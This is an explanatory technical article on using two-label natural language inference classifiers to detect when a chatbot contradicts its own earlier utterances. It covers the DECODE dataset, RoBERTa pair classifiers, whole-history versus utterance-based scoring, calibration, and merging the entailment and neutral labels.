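# Detecting a chatbot's self-contradictions with two-label natural language inference

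## Self-contradiction in chatbots and the labels of natural language inference

A chatbot contradicts itself when one of its replies conflicts with something it said earlier in the same conversation. One way to detect such conflicts automatically is with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. To check a chatbot, a developer gives the classifier an earlier statement and the new reply, and looks only at whether the result is a contradiction. The detector therefore uses two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction, instead of NLI's usual three.

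The standard example of the problem comes from one of the first neural chatbots. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each sentence from the one before. When a user asked for its job, the model answered "i'm a lawyer". When the user then asked what it did, it answered "i'm a doctor". Vinyals and Le had expected this kind of inconsistency, given the simple model and the data. No part of the system tracked its persona, and the training rewarded only a likely next line. Subtitles contain lines from many characters, so both answers are plausible replies to a question about work. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, opened with this exchange and concluded that making replies more plausible will not remove the error, because each answer is already plausible by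 itself.

Other systems contradicted themselves in the same way. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), by Jiwei Li, Michel Galley and colleagues, lists answers from a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18, and its subject at college as psychology and then as English literature. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2021), by Nie, Williamson and colleagues, points to continuing contradictions even in BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with up to 9.4 billion parameters. One bot in the paper's collection said it was a stay-at-home mom and, when the user asked how many kids it had, replied that it had none yet.

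Those systems are long obsolete, but chatbots still contradict themselves in subtler ways. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which generates test conversations for models that grade other models, includes self-contradiction among seven typical failures of assistants over several turns. Its flawed assistant shifts a qualifier or reframes a claim that it had earlier got right, rather than changing its profession. Detection has also stayed difficult, at least for the language models tested in *VISTA* (2025).

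### Own words, persona and world

An utterance is everything one speaker says in one turn, whether a single word or a whole paragraph. Self-contradiction is a conflict between utterances of the same speaker. Two other kinds of error resemble it closely.

One kind of self-contradiction involves a persona, a short list of facts that a chatbot is supposed to treat as true of itself, such as having a dog or working as a lawyer. Welleck and colleagues call a reply that conflicts with this list a persona contradiction, and distinguish it from a reply that conflicts with an earlier utterance. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot can break its persona in its first reply, before it has said anything it could contradict, and a chatbot with no persona can still claim to be a lawyer in one turn and a doctor in the next.

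The other is factual error. The subtitle model of Vinyals and Le also answered that a spider has three legs, which would be wrong but consistent if it gave that answer every time. If it had first answered eight and then three, a detector could have flagged the conflict without any information about spiders. Checking for self-contradiction is appealing largely because it needs only a transcript. The title of the paper by Nie and colleagues illustrates the difference with a speaker who likes fish, especially dolphins. Dolphins are mammals, as a footnote in the paper points out, so the speaker is mistaken but has not contradicted anything said earlier.

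Self-contradictions cannot be fully separated from factual errors. Recognizing the conflict in the stay-at-home mom's answers requires knowing that mothers have children, even though the error is internal to the conversation. Some errors are also of both kinds. If an assistant states a fact in its second turn and contradicts it in its fifth, Tang and colleagues count this as a self-contradiction rather than a generic hallucination, although their definition takes the earlier claim to be correct, which makes the later one false as well. The two-label detector is designed to detect conflicts between a speaker's own statements and cannot determine which statement is true.

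### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

In NLI the first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label describes how the premise bears on the truth of the hypothesis, as a reader with ordinary background knowledge would judge it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the three labels to their crowdworkers with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", and three possible second captions.

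| Label | Given the premise, the hypothesis is | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | definitely true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

A neutral hypothesis can be about the same subject as the premise. The puppies chasing a stick may well be the dogs in the field, but the premise does not settle it. A remark about lunch would also be neutral. Entailment has a direction, so two dogs in a field imply animals outdoors, but not the reverse. A pair classifier is a model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each label.

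Natural language inference began with only two labels. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran a competition for PASCAL, a European research network, and described it in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*. Each system received a short text, mostly from the news, and a hypothesis, and had to judge whether a person would infer the hypothesis from the text. If guerrillas killed a peasant, they killed a civilian, so the answer is True. If American Airlines began laying off flight attendants, it does not follow that the airline will recall them, so the answer is False. The organisers wanted one test for question answering, summarisation, translation and other applications that must recognise the same meaning in different words. For most of these applications, it matters little why a hypothesis does not follow.

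The answer False covered both what the text ruled out and what it left open, a difference that matters a great deal for consistency. In one pair from the third competition, the text reports that a digital rights group has asked Italy's government to investigate Sony, and the hypothesis is that the government investigates Sony. The correct answer was NO, yet nothing in the text rules out an investigation. That year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added an optional pilot task with three answers, YES, NO and UNKNOWN. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes the pilot as a way to drive systems towards more precise distinctions. The three-way decision entered the main competition a year later, and the 2009 edition offered it alongside the old two-way task, according to *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual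 Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues).

Once contradiction had its own label, it proved to be rare and hard to detect. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts 72 contradictions among the 800 pairs of the 2007 test set, and explains why a system that does well on entailment may do badly on contradiction. For example, a text describes police defusing some rockets while about 100 people are working in the plant, and the hypothesis is that 100 people were injured. A system can reject entailment because the text mentions no injuries, but to find the contradiction it must infer that defused rockets cannot go off and so cannot have hurt anyone.

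Bowman and colleagues overcame the shortage by asking each crowdworker to write one hypothesis for every label. This produced 570,152 pairs, divided almost evenly among the labels, and for the first time there was enough data to train neural networks competitively on the task. NLI then became a standard test of how well a model represents meaning, partly because each example has only two short texts and one label, and requires no search or memory. The crowdworkers who checked about a tenth of the pairs agreed most on contradiction (0.77) and least on neutral (0.60), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is mildly encouraging for a detector that needs only the contradiction label, though the pairs describe photos and don't come from conversations.

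The three labels can be merged back into two in more than one way. Bowman and colleagues combined contradiction and neutral as non-entailment to compare their data with older systems. Nie and colleagues later combined entailment and neutral as non-contradiction, because they were looking only for inconsistency.

### How strict a contradiction has to be

In logic, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. De Marneffe and colleagues found this definition too narrow to be useful and proposed that two sentences contradict when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Under their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", even though each could have sold the other a boat.

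They also require both sentences to concern the same event, so the diameter of Pluto's moon does not conflict with the diameter of Titan. Often the text does not show whether the event is the same. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. They largely avoided the problem by having both sentences describe the same photo. A conversation helps a little in the same way, because "I" refers to one person for as long as one speaker is talking. It helps much less with time, since a speaker who mentions having soup for dinner and later mentions having pasta may be describing two different evenings.

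Welleck and colleagues loosened the definition further for dialogue. They count two utterances as contradictory if the same persona would be unlikely to say both. Under this definition, looking forward to a basketball game contradicts disliking sporting events, and being a lawyer contradicts being a doctor. They concede that the second pair is not strictly a logical inconsistency, since a person can be both. The definition is sensible for chatbots, because odd pairs of statements put users off whether or not they are logically inconsistent. It also means that the label "contradiction" in this literature is a judgement of what is likely, and people differ in such judgements.

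### One pair at a time

Carrying NLI over to conversation takes one large assumption, and Welleck and colleagues state it openly. Let speakers A and B alternate, so that the conversation is $u_1^A, u_2^B, u_3^A, \dots, u_T^B$, and let A's persona be the sentences $p_1^A, \dots, p_m^A$. The assumption is that whenever A contradicts an earlier utterance, the conflict lies within a single pair $(u_i^A, u_j^A)$, and that whenever A contradicts the persona, it lies within a single pair $(u_i^A, p_k^A)$. Given that, an ordinary NLI function

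$$f_{\text{NLI}}(s_1, s_2) \rightarrow \{E, N, C\}$$

is enough, where the three letters stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Apply it to the pairs, and every C marks a consistency error. Welleck and colleagues leave out any relation that takes more than two sentences to express.

The assumption reduces a problem about whole conversations to one about two short texts, for which classifiers and training data already existed. It fits the lawyer and the doctor exactly. It fits the chatbot with two ages less well, because its replies, "16 and you?" and "18", conflict only when read with the user's questions. It also does not cover a speaker who makes three statements that cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

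Welleck and colleagues proposed using natural language inference to detect when a chatbot's reply contradicts either its persona or its previous utterances. Their experiments compared candidate replies only with persona sentences. In a footnote, they left the comparison with previous utterances to future work.

### The DECODE task

Nie and colleagues took up that comparison with a task and dataset named DECODE, short for dialogue contradiction detection. The input is a conversation, or a piece of one, as a list of utterances:

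$$x = \{u_0, u_1, \dots, u_n\}$$

The detector outputs a label $y$, which is 1 if the last utterance $u_n$ contradicts information in $u_0, \dots, u_{n-1}$ and 0 if it does not. Preferably, it also returns a set of indices $I \subseteq \{0, 1, \dots, n-1\}$ of the earlier utterances that $u_n$ contradicts. This evidence is optional, but it shows whether a detector that gave the right label also found the right conflict.

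In the stay-at-home mom example, the user opens with a remark about the weather ($u_0$), the bot asks about the user's work ($u_1$), and the user mentions a doctor's office and returns the question ($u_2$). The bot says it is a stay-at-home mom ($u_3$), the user asks how many kids it has ($u_4$), and the bot replies that it has none yet ($u_5$). So $n = 5$, the correct label is $y = 1$, and the evidence is $I = \{3\}$.

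The detector checks only the last utterance for contradiction, so checking a whole conversation means running it on each reply. The contradiction need not be about a personal fact. In one of the dataset's conversations between people, a speaker hopes that some old friends will stay in touch and soon afterwards advises the other person to forget about them.

The formal statement is broader than the intended problem in two ways. First, read literally, it covers a reply that contradicts the other speaker, which is ordinary disagreement. The people who wrote the contradictory conversations had one speaker contradict something that same speaker had said, and Nie and colleagues describe their data this way. Second, the statement allows a conflict that involves more than one pair of utterances, since $I$ may contain several utterances that contradict $u_n$ only when taken together. The detector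 that Nie and colleagues recommend restores the one-pair assumption, because it compares the last utterance with the same speaker's earlier ones, one at a time.

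## How a pair classifier checks a reply against earlier turns

Nie and colleagues built their detector on a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a lot of text and needs only a little extra training for a new task. They mainly used RoBERTa, a 2019 revision of Google's BERT. The extra training turns the encoder into a pair classifier, and a simple rule combines the classifier's scores into a single judgment about the whole conversation.

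### From two texts to one score

The encoder takes a single sequence as input, so the classifier must first join the two texts. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a classification marker at the front and a separator between the texts, and adds a signal to every token (a word or part of a word) to show which text it belongs to. RoBERTa omits that signal. The version distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, marks the boundary with two separators in a row. In the stay-at-home mom example, the input is a start marker, "I am a stay at home mom.", two separators, "I don't have any kids yet, but I plan on getting married soon", and an end marker.

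The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses self-attention, which recomputes every vector from a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence. The sequence contains both texts, so the vector for "kids" can include information from "mom" as early as the first layer. Earlier systems commonly encoded the two texts separately and compared them afterwards. Encoding them together suits contradiction detection because the conflict often depends on one word in each text, but the encoder must run in full on every new pair because it can't reuse results from other pairs.

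After the last layer, the vector at the front marker serves as a summary of the pair. Call it $C$, with $H$ numbers. Devlin and colleagues add only one new component for classification, a matrix $W$ with one row for each label. Multiplying it by $C$ gives one raw score per label, and a function called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, contradiction ($c$) and non-contradiction ($n$), the result is

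$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{z_n}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_c - z_n)}}$$

where $z_c$ and $z_n$ are the raw scores. Only their difference matters. If $z_c = 2$ and $z_n = -1$, the probability of contradiction is about 0.95. In the larger version of BERT, $H$ is 1,024, so a two-label matrix has 2,048 weights, next to about 340 million in the encoder.

Training uses pairs with known labels and a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The penalty for the example pair is about 0.05 if the pair really is a contradiction and about 3 if it is not, because the correct label then received a probability of only 0.05. Training adjusts all the weights, in both the encoder and $W$, to reduce the average penalty. This takes little compute once the encoder exists. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can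 be reproduced in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

Most of the classifier's knowledge of language therefore comes from pretraining, in which the encoder learned to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text, an exercise that Devlin and colleagues designed with tasks like NLI in mind. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped that exercise and found that results stayed the same or improved slightly. They also increased the training text from 16 to more than 160 gigabytes.

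The choice of encoder mattered most on conversations with real chatbots. After the same training on DECODE, detectors built on the encoders RoBERTa, Electra and BART all scored between 93% and 95% on conversations between people. On the chatbot conversations, RoBERTa scored 84.7%, Electra 80.8%, BART 79.2% and the original BERT 75.5%. Nie and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa benefited from broader pretraining text, though they did not test this.

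Classifiers of this kind can be far too confident, so a softmax output of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of such pairs are contradictions. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which describes a system for checking facts in dialogue, corrects for this by dividing the raw scores of its NLI model by a constant before the softmax. The constant that best fitted a set of labelled examples was 4.96. Dividing by 4.96 would lower the 0.95 in the example to 0.65. In a two-label classifier, the correction does not change which label is more probable, but it matters a great deal to anyone who sets a threshold of 0.9 and expects few mistakes above it.

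### Swapping the two texts

Contradiction, unlike entailment, always holds in both directions, because "if A, then not B" is equivalent to "if B, then not A". A classifier that detects contradictions by their meaning should therefore give the same label when the two texts are swapped. The encoder doesn't guarantee this, because it represents the position of every token and the texts in each training example come in a fixed order.

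In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) tested six pre-BERT NLI models this way. On contradiction pairs, the accuracy of one of them, ESIM, fell from 86.1% to 70.1% after the swap. A related model that also used information about synonyms and antonyms dropped less, from 84.5% to 79.6%. Such drops probably occur because crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often use words such as "no" or "nobody". A classifier can then do well by looking for those words in the second text, and the swap moves them to the first.

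BERT had the same weakness. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, ran it in both orders on 100,000 pairs of image captions. When it predicted contradiction in one order, there was about a 60% chance that its verdict in the other order would be inconsistent. The captions were random ones on the same topic, so the figure may be lower for clear contradictions. Li and colleagues greatly reduced the inconsistency by training on mirrored pairs with an additional penalty,

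$$L_{\text{sym}} = \sum \left| \log c_{(P,H)} - \log c_{(H,P)} \right|$$

where $c_{(P,H)}$ is the probability of contradiction with $P$ as the premise and $H$ as the hypothesis. The penalty is zero only when both orders give the same probability. The mirrored pairs need no labels, since the penalty compares the model's outputs only with each other.

Nie and colleagues score each pair in one order, with the earlier utterance first and the reply second. More recent systems for other tasks score both orders and combine the results. *BiCon-Gate* keeps the higher contradiction probability, so that a conflict in either direction counts. *RADAR* (2026), a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product), so that one direction cannot dominate. If the two orders gave 0.9 and 0.2, *BiCon-Gate*'s rule would return 0.9 and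 *RADAR*'s about 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.5 only *BiCon-Gate*'s rule would flag the pair.

### Two ways to use the history

A pair classifier needs exactly two texts, and a conversation contains many. Nie and colleagues tried two solutions. The whole-history method, which they call "unstructured", joins all the earlier utterances into one long text and compares the reply with it once:

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta([u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}], u_n)$$

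Here $f_\theta$ is the pair classifier with trained weights $\theta$, and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the last utterance $u_n$ contradicts the conversation. A marker before each utterance identifies the speaker. The classifier has to learn from examples what these markers imply, including that a conflict between two speakers is a disagreement rather than a self-contradiction.

The utterance-based method makes that choice in advance. It collects the earlier utterances of the speaker who gave the reply into a set $S$, scores the reply against each of them separately, and keeps the highest score:

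$$\hat{y} = \max \{ f_\theta^{UB}(u_i, u_n) : u_i \in S \}$$

The superscript $UB$ marks a classifier trained for single pairs of utterances. In both methods, the detector reports a contradiction when $\hat{y}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.5 by default. The utterance-based method can also identify the conflicting utterances, by listing every pair whose score exceeds a second threshold $\eta_e$:

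$$I = \{ i : f_\theta^{UB}(u_i, u_n) > \eta_e \}$$

If the two thresholds are equal, the list has at least one entry exactly when the detector reports a contradiction. If $\eta_e$ is higher than $\tau$, the detector can report a contradiction while the list is empty.

Liu and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa on sequences of at most 512 tokens, so the whole-history method has to cut long conversations, which may remove the statement that the reply contradicts. The utterance-based method can handle any number of turns as long as each pair fits within the limit. Pairs fit when chatbots spoke a sentence or two at a time, but a current assistant often writes several paragraphs, and two replies of 300 tokens each would together exceed the limit.

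The utterance-based method also needs more encoder runs. Checking a speaker's twenty-first utterance against the previous 20 takes 20 runs, and checking all 21 utterances this way takes 210. However, each run covers only a short text, and the runs can happen in parallel.

### The stay-at-home mom, pair by pair

In the stay-at-home mom's conversation, the last utterance is $u_5$ and the bot's earlier utterances are $u_1$ and $u_3$, so the set $S$ contains two utterances and the classifier scores two pairs. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

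| Earlier utterance by the bot | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: What do you do for a living? | $u_5$: I don't have any kids yet, but I plan on getting married soon | 0.02 |
| $u_3$: I am a stay at home mom. | $u_5$: I don't have any kids yet, but I plan on getting married soon | 0.91 |

The higher score, 0.91, exceeds 0.5, so the detector reports a contradiction. With $\eta_e$ also at 0.5, the evidence is $I = \{3\}$, which is correct. The first pair adds no evidence because a question about someone's job contains no claim that the reply could contradict.

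The example also shows why the method takes the maximum. A single conflict makes a reply contradictory, however many earlier utterances it agrees with. The average of the two scores is 0.465, which is below the threshold, and every additional harmless utterance would lower it further. The maximum does not combine weak signals, though. If three earlier utterances each scored 0.45 against a reply, the result would still be 0.45.

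Restricting $S$ to one speaker keeps the classifier from mistaking a difference between speakers for a contradiction. In $u_2$ the user mentions working in a doctor's office, and in $u_3$ the bot calls itself a stay-at-home mom, which would conflict if one person had said both. The utterance-based method never compares these statements, while the whole-history method has to rely on the speaker markers to tell them apart. The restriction also removes the user's questions, which can hide a contradiction when the bot's answer depends on the question for its meaning. Here the bot repeated the word "kids", but if it had said only "none yet", the second pair would have contained no visible conflict.

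On DECODE's main test, the utterance-based detector gave the correct label for 93.2% of conversations, and for 80.9% it also listed exactly the right earlier utterances. Crowdworkers had marked 87.9% of the utterances it listed as evidence, and it found 87.2% of all the utterances they marked. So when the detector correctly reports a contradiction, it has usually identified the earlier utterances that conflict with the reply. The whole-history method gives no such evidence to check.

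### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar conversations

Nie and colleagues compared the two methods using the same encoder, RoBERTa, and the same training conversations from DECODE. The main one of their four test sets has 4,216 conversations between people. In half of them, a crowdworker added one or two utterances to an existing conversation so that it ended in a self-contradiction. The other half are ordinary conversations from the same sources, with the same distribution of lengths, so a classifier can't infer the label from length alone. The human-bot test set has 764 conversations between crowdworkers and a range of chatbots, and half of them end with the bot contradicting itself.

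The other two test sets are altered versions of the contradictory conversations in the main test. In one, Nie and colleagues inserted two random utterances between the conflicting statements, leaving the contradiction in place. In the other, they deleted the earlier utterances that the reply contradicts, so the correct label becomes non-contradiction. For each deleted utterance, they also deleted a neighbouring one by the other speaker to keep the speakers alternating.

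| Test set | Contradictions in the set | Whole-history method | Utterance-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | half | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Human-bot | half | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Two turns added | all | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Contradicted turns removed | none | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-history method is better on the main test, which resembles its training data. But on chatbot conversations, the intended use, it is almost 15 points worse, a difference of about 112 out of 764 conversations.

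The removal test helps explain the reversal. It deletes the statement that the last utterance contradicted and leaves the last utterance as the crowdworker wrote it. In one example, a speaker responds to a mention of Brussels sprouts and liver with "Oh, disgusting" and later says that the dish sounds delicious. Without the first remark, the second contradicts nothing. The whole-history detector still reported a contradiction in 65.6% of such conversations, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

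The detector can make this mistake because the two labels in its training data come from different kinds of writing. People told to contradict something wrote the contradictory endings, while people who were just talking wrote the ordinary ones. If the first group tends to write abrupt reversals or emphatic opinions, a classifier can learn to recognise that style and ignore the rest of the conversation. This shortcut works on the main test, where the endings come from the same two sources, and it still works when Nie and colleagues add turns, because the ending stays the same. It fails when they remove the contradicted statement, and it is of little use on chatbots, which contradict themselves in their ordinary style. Nie and colleagues likewise attribute the 34.4% to superficial patterns that remain after the removal.

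The test with added turns is weak evidence on its own, because a detector that flagged every conversation would score 100% on it and 0% on the removal test. Averaging the two scores gives about 66% for the whole-history method and 85% for the utterance-based method, close to their results on chatbots.

The utterance-based method also relies on the shortcut to some extent. Adding two turns gives it one more pair to score and leaves the others unchanged, so its highest score cannot fall. It therefore caught at most about 91.5% of the contradictions in the main test, where half of the conversations contain one. To reach 93.2% accuracy overall, it must have wrongly flagged no more than about 5% of the conversations without a contradiction. Yet it flagged 21.6% of the conversations from which the contradicted statement had been removed, even though the removal left fewer pairs to compare. Crowdworkers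 may have failed to mark some of the conflicting statements, which would explain part of the increase. The rest probably comes from the style of the last utterance.

### Whether the other speaker is to blame

Unlike the whole-history method, the utterance-based method compares one pair at a time and leaves out everything the other speaker says. The whole-history method could do badly on chatbots only because it counts disagreement between the speakers as self-contradiction. Nie and colleagues checked this with a control that joins only the replying speaker's earlier utterances and scores the reply against them once.

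On the main test, the control scored 96.7%, about the same as the full history. On the human-bot test, it scored 73.17%, against 70.03% for the full history and 84.69% for the utterance-based method. Leaving out the other speaker therefore closes about a fifth of the gap, and most of the advantage comes from comparing utterances one at a time. Nie and colleagues did not report the control's result on the removal test, so disagreement may have contributed more to the 34.4%.

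The training examples may be one reason for the advantage. For the utterance-based method, Nie and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of utterances sampled from DECODE conversations. If some of these pairs combine a contradictory ending with an earlier utterance it does not contradict, the same ending appears under both labels. The classifier then cannot predict the label from the ending's style and has to use the other utterance. In the whole-history method's training data, each ending appears with only one label.

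Nie and colleagues concluded that a standard encoder does not learn the structure of a conversation on its own, at least from data like theirs, and that building the structure into the method helps. This may not hold for much larger models. *VISTA*, which uses general language models to check an assistant's claims, did much worse when it checked claims in isolation. In one comparison, adding the full conversation raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 61.2 points, mainly because the model detected contradictions it had missed. Those models had not been fine-tuned on 27,184 conversations with a telltale style, and they could make better use of the context.

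### The cost of taking the maximum

Taking the highest score means that one mistaken pair is enough to flag a reply. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags a harmless pair with probability $p$, and that its mistakes on different pairs are independent. For a consistent reply with $k$ earlier utterances by the same speaker, the probability of a false alarm is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

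With $p$ at 1%, a reply checked against five earlier utterances has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. With 20 earlier utterances the chance is 18%, and with 50 it is 39%. The chance rises with the length of the conversation even though the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Checking every reply of a consistent speaker with 21 utterances takes 210 comparisons, which give an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

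Assuming that the classifier's mistakes are independent is pessimistic. All the pairs for one reply share that reply, so if its wording misleads the classifier, the mistakes will tend to occur together. With 20 predecessors, the chance of a false alarm must lie between 1%, when all the mistakes coincide, and 20%, when they never do. Since 18% is near the top of that range, a real detector will probably do better. The chance still cannot fall as the history grows, because adding a pair never lowers the maximum.

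The tests on DECODE show little of this increase in false alarms because the conversations are short. The original human-bot conversations average about 12 utterances, so a bot's last reply follows about five of its own earlier turns. A developer who set a threshold on such conversations and applied it to much longer ones should expect more false alarms. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for a reply with 20 earlier turns, still assuming independence, the rate for each pair would have to fall to about 0.05%. That requires a higher threshold, which would miss more real contradictions. Scoring every pair in both orders and keeping the higher result, as *BiCon-Gate* does, would create more chances for error.

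Another way to limit the problem is to make fewer comparisons. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model to extract individual facts from each turn. The model labels each fact by what it describes, such as a quantity or an effect, and by whether it is a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothetical. The system compares two facts only if these labels match, and it uses rules instead of an NLI classifier. A question about someone's job would presumably yield no fact, so it could not cause a false alarm. However, the system cannot find a conflict involving a fact that the language model missed or mislabelled.

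## Why entailment and neutral are merged into one label

Most corpora that could train a contradiction detector have three labels, but the classifier that Nie and colleagues built has only two outputs. They justify this in one sentence, saying that their task centres on detecting inconsistency. That reason supports having two outputs but doesn't settle when to merge the labels. A developer can train an ordinary three-label model and combine its outputs afterwards, or relabel the training data first and train a model that never learns to tell entailment from neutral.

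### Adding the probabilities after training

A three-label classifier gives each pair three probabilities that sum to 1: $p_E$ for entailment, $p_N$ for neutral and $p_C$ for contradiction. Adding the first two gives the probability of non-contradiction:

$$p_{\text{non}} = p_E + p_N = 1 - p_C$$

Suppose the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. A three-label classifier would report contradiction because it is the most probable label. Adding the first two probabilities gives non-contradiction 0.55, so a two-label classifier would report non-contradiction from the same model output. With the merged label, contradiction must be more probable than entailment and neutral combined, rather than just more probable than each.

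The two rules can disagree only when $p_C$ lies between one third and one half. Below a third, one of the other labels must be more probable, and above a half, contradiction wins under either rule. In between, adding is always the more cautious choice. In terms of the raw scores that go into the softmax, it requires

$$e^{z_C} > e^{z_E} + e^{z_N}$$

If entailment and neutral have equal raw scores, contradiction is the most probable of the three labels whenever its score is higher than theirs. To be more probable than the two combined, its score must be higher by more than the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

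Such cases may be rare. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four three-label models on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. They tried both rules for converting the models' answers to two labels and found little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to one label. They merged neutral with contradiction instead of with entailment, but when one label has more than half of the probability, the rules agree whichever two labels a developer combines.

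Those models may have been overconfident, though. Take a pair with raw scores of 3 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and 0 for entailment. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and both rules give a verdict of contradiction. If the raw scores are first divided by 4.96, the constant that *BiCon-Gate* uses to correct its NLI model's overconfidence, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Contradiction is still the most likely of the three labels, but neutral and entailment now add up to 0.55, so the two rules give different verdicts. Because the correction can change the verdict when those two probabilities are added, a developer who applies it should choose the threshold again afterwards.

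A detector that compares the highest contradiction score with a threshold doesn't need to add the entailment and neutral probabilities, since doing so leaves $p_C$ unchanged. Welleck and colleagues, for example, used only the contradiction score to re-rank replies. A developer who wants to flag the pair with a contradiction score of 0.45 can lower the threshold to 0.4 and still see how the remaining probability is split between entailment and neutral.

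### Retraining on merged labels

The second procedure changes what the model learns. Take a pair whose correct label is neutral, and suppose that a three-label model gives it 0.60 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The cross-entropy penalty is then

$$-\ln 0.35 \approx 1.05$$

With merged labels the correct answer is non-contradiction. A two-label model that is equally sure there is no contradiction gives that answer 0.95, and the penalty almost disappears:

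$$-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Merging the labels also changes the size of each correction. For a softmax classifier, the slope of the penalty with respect to a label's raw score is the label's predicted probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. Training on the three-label version therefore pushes the neutral score up with a strength of 0.65, the entailment score down with a strength of 0.60, and the contradiction score down with a strength of only 0.05. Nearly all of the correction goes toward separating neutral from entailment, a distinction that a contradiction detector never uses. In the two-label version, training pushes the contradiction score down and the non-contradiction score up, each with a strength of 0.05.

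The penalty on a contradiction pair is $-\ln p_C$ whether or not the other two labels are merged. Retraining with merged labels therefore changes only what the model learns from the entailment and neutral pairs, which make up two thirds of a balanced three-label corpus.

It is unclear whether merging the labels improves contradiction detection. An encoder that no longer has to separate entailment from neutral can use that capacity to detect contradictions. But learning what a sentence implies may also help it detect what the sentence rules out. For example, a model that has learned to infer that a stay-at-home mom has children is better able to detect the contradiction when she says she has none.

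McCoy and colleagues come closest to testing whether it matters if labels are merged before or after training, though they too merged neutral with contradiction. They describe the results of the two methods as similar, but BERT's figures differ somewhat. One set contains pairs such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. BERT got 16% of these right with labels merged after training and 4% with labels merged before. On another set, where the second sentence is a clause taken out of the first, it got 16% with labels merged after training and 20% with labels merged before. Guessing would score 50%, so BERT did badly with both methods, and these results are weak evidence about which is better.

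There appears to be no published comparison of two-label and three-label training for dialogue, so the case for merging rests on arguments rather than experiments. Nie and colleagues report their main results only for two-label classifiers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CDCONV*, a benchmark of 11,660 short conversations with Chinese chatbots, also merged entailment and neutral when they trained on NLI data, and they had no three-label model for comparison. An experiment comparing the two would be easy to run with the same encoder and the same pairs, choosing a threshold separately for each version.

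### Three arguments for merging

Nie and colleagues give the simplest argument for merging the labels, which is that the task is only to detect contradictions. This justifies a two-valued answer, but a three-label model can also provide one. A better version of the argument concerns how the labels relate to one another.

The rule that one conflict is enough, which is the reason for taking the maximum over utterances, also holds within a single hypothesis. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, built a classifier on this principle. It divides the hypothesis into short spans and judges each against the premise. If a man in a wetsuit is walking out of the water, the hypothesis that he walks out carrying a surfboard has several spans that the premise supports and one, the surfboard, that it leaves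 open. The rules for the whole hypothesis run in a fixed order:

- If any span contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction.
- If no span does, but at least one is neutral, the label is neutral.
- Otherwise the label is entailment.

The first rule does not distinguish entailment from neutral, so Stacey and colleagues train two separate yes-or-no detectors. The contradiction detector treats both neutral and entailment examples as negatives, so it learns from the same merged labels that Nie and colleagues use. The neutral detector skips contradictory examples during training, because a hypothesis that contradicts the premise may or may not also add new information. The combined system was almost as accurate as an ordinary model on the photo-caption pairs of Bowman and colleagues. A developer can therefore check for contradictions alone, and check separately whether a reply adds information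 if that matters too.

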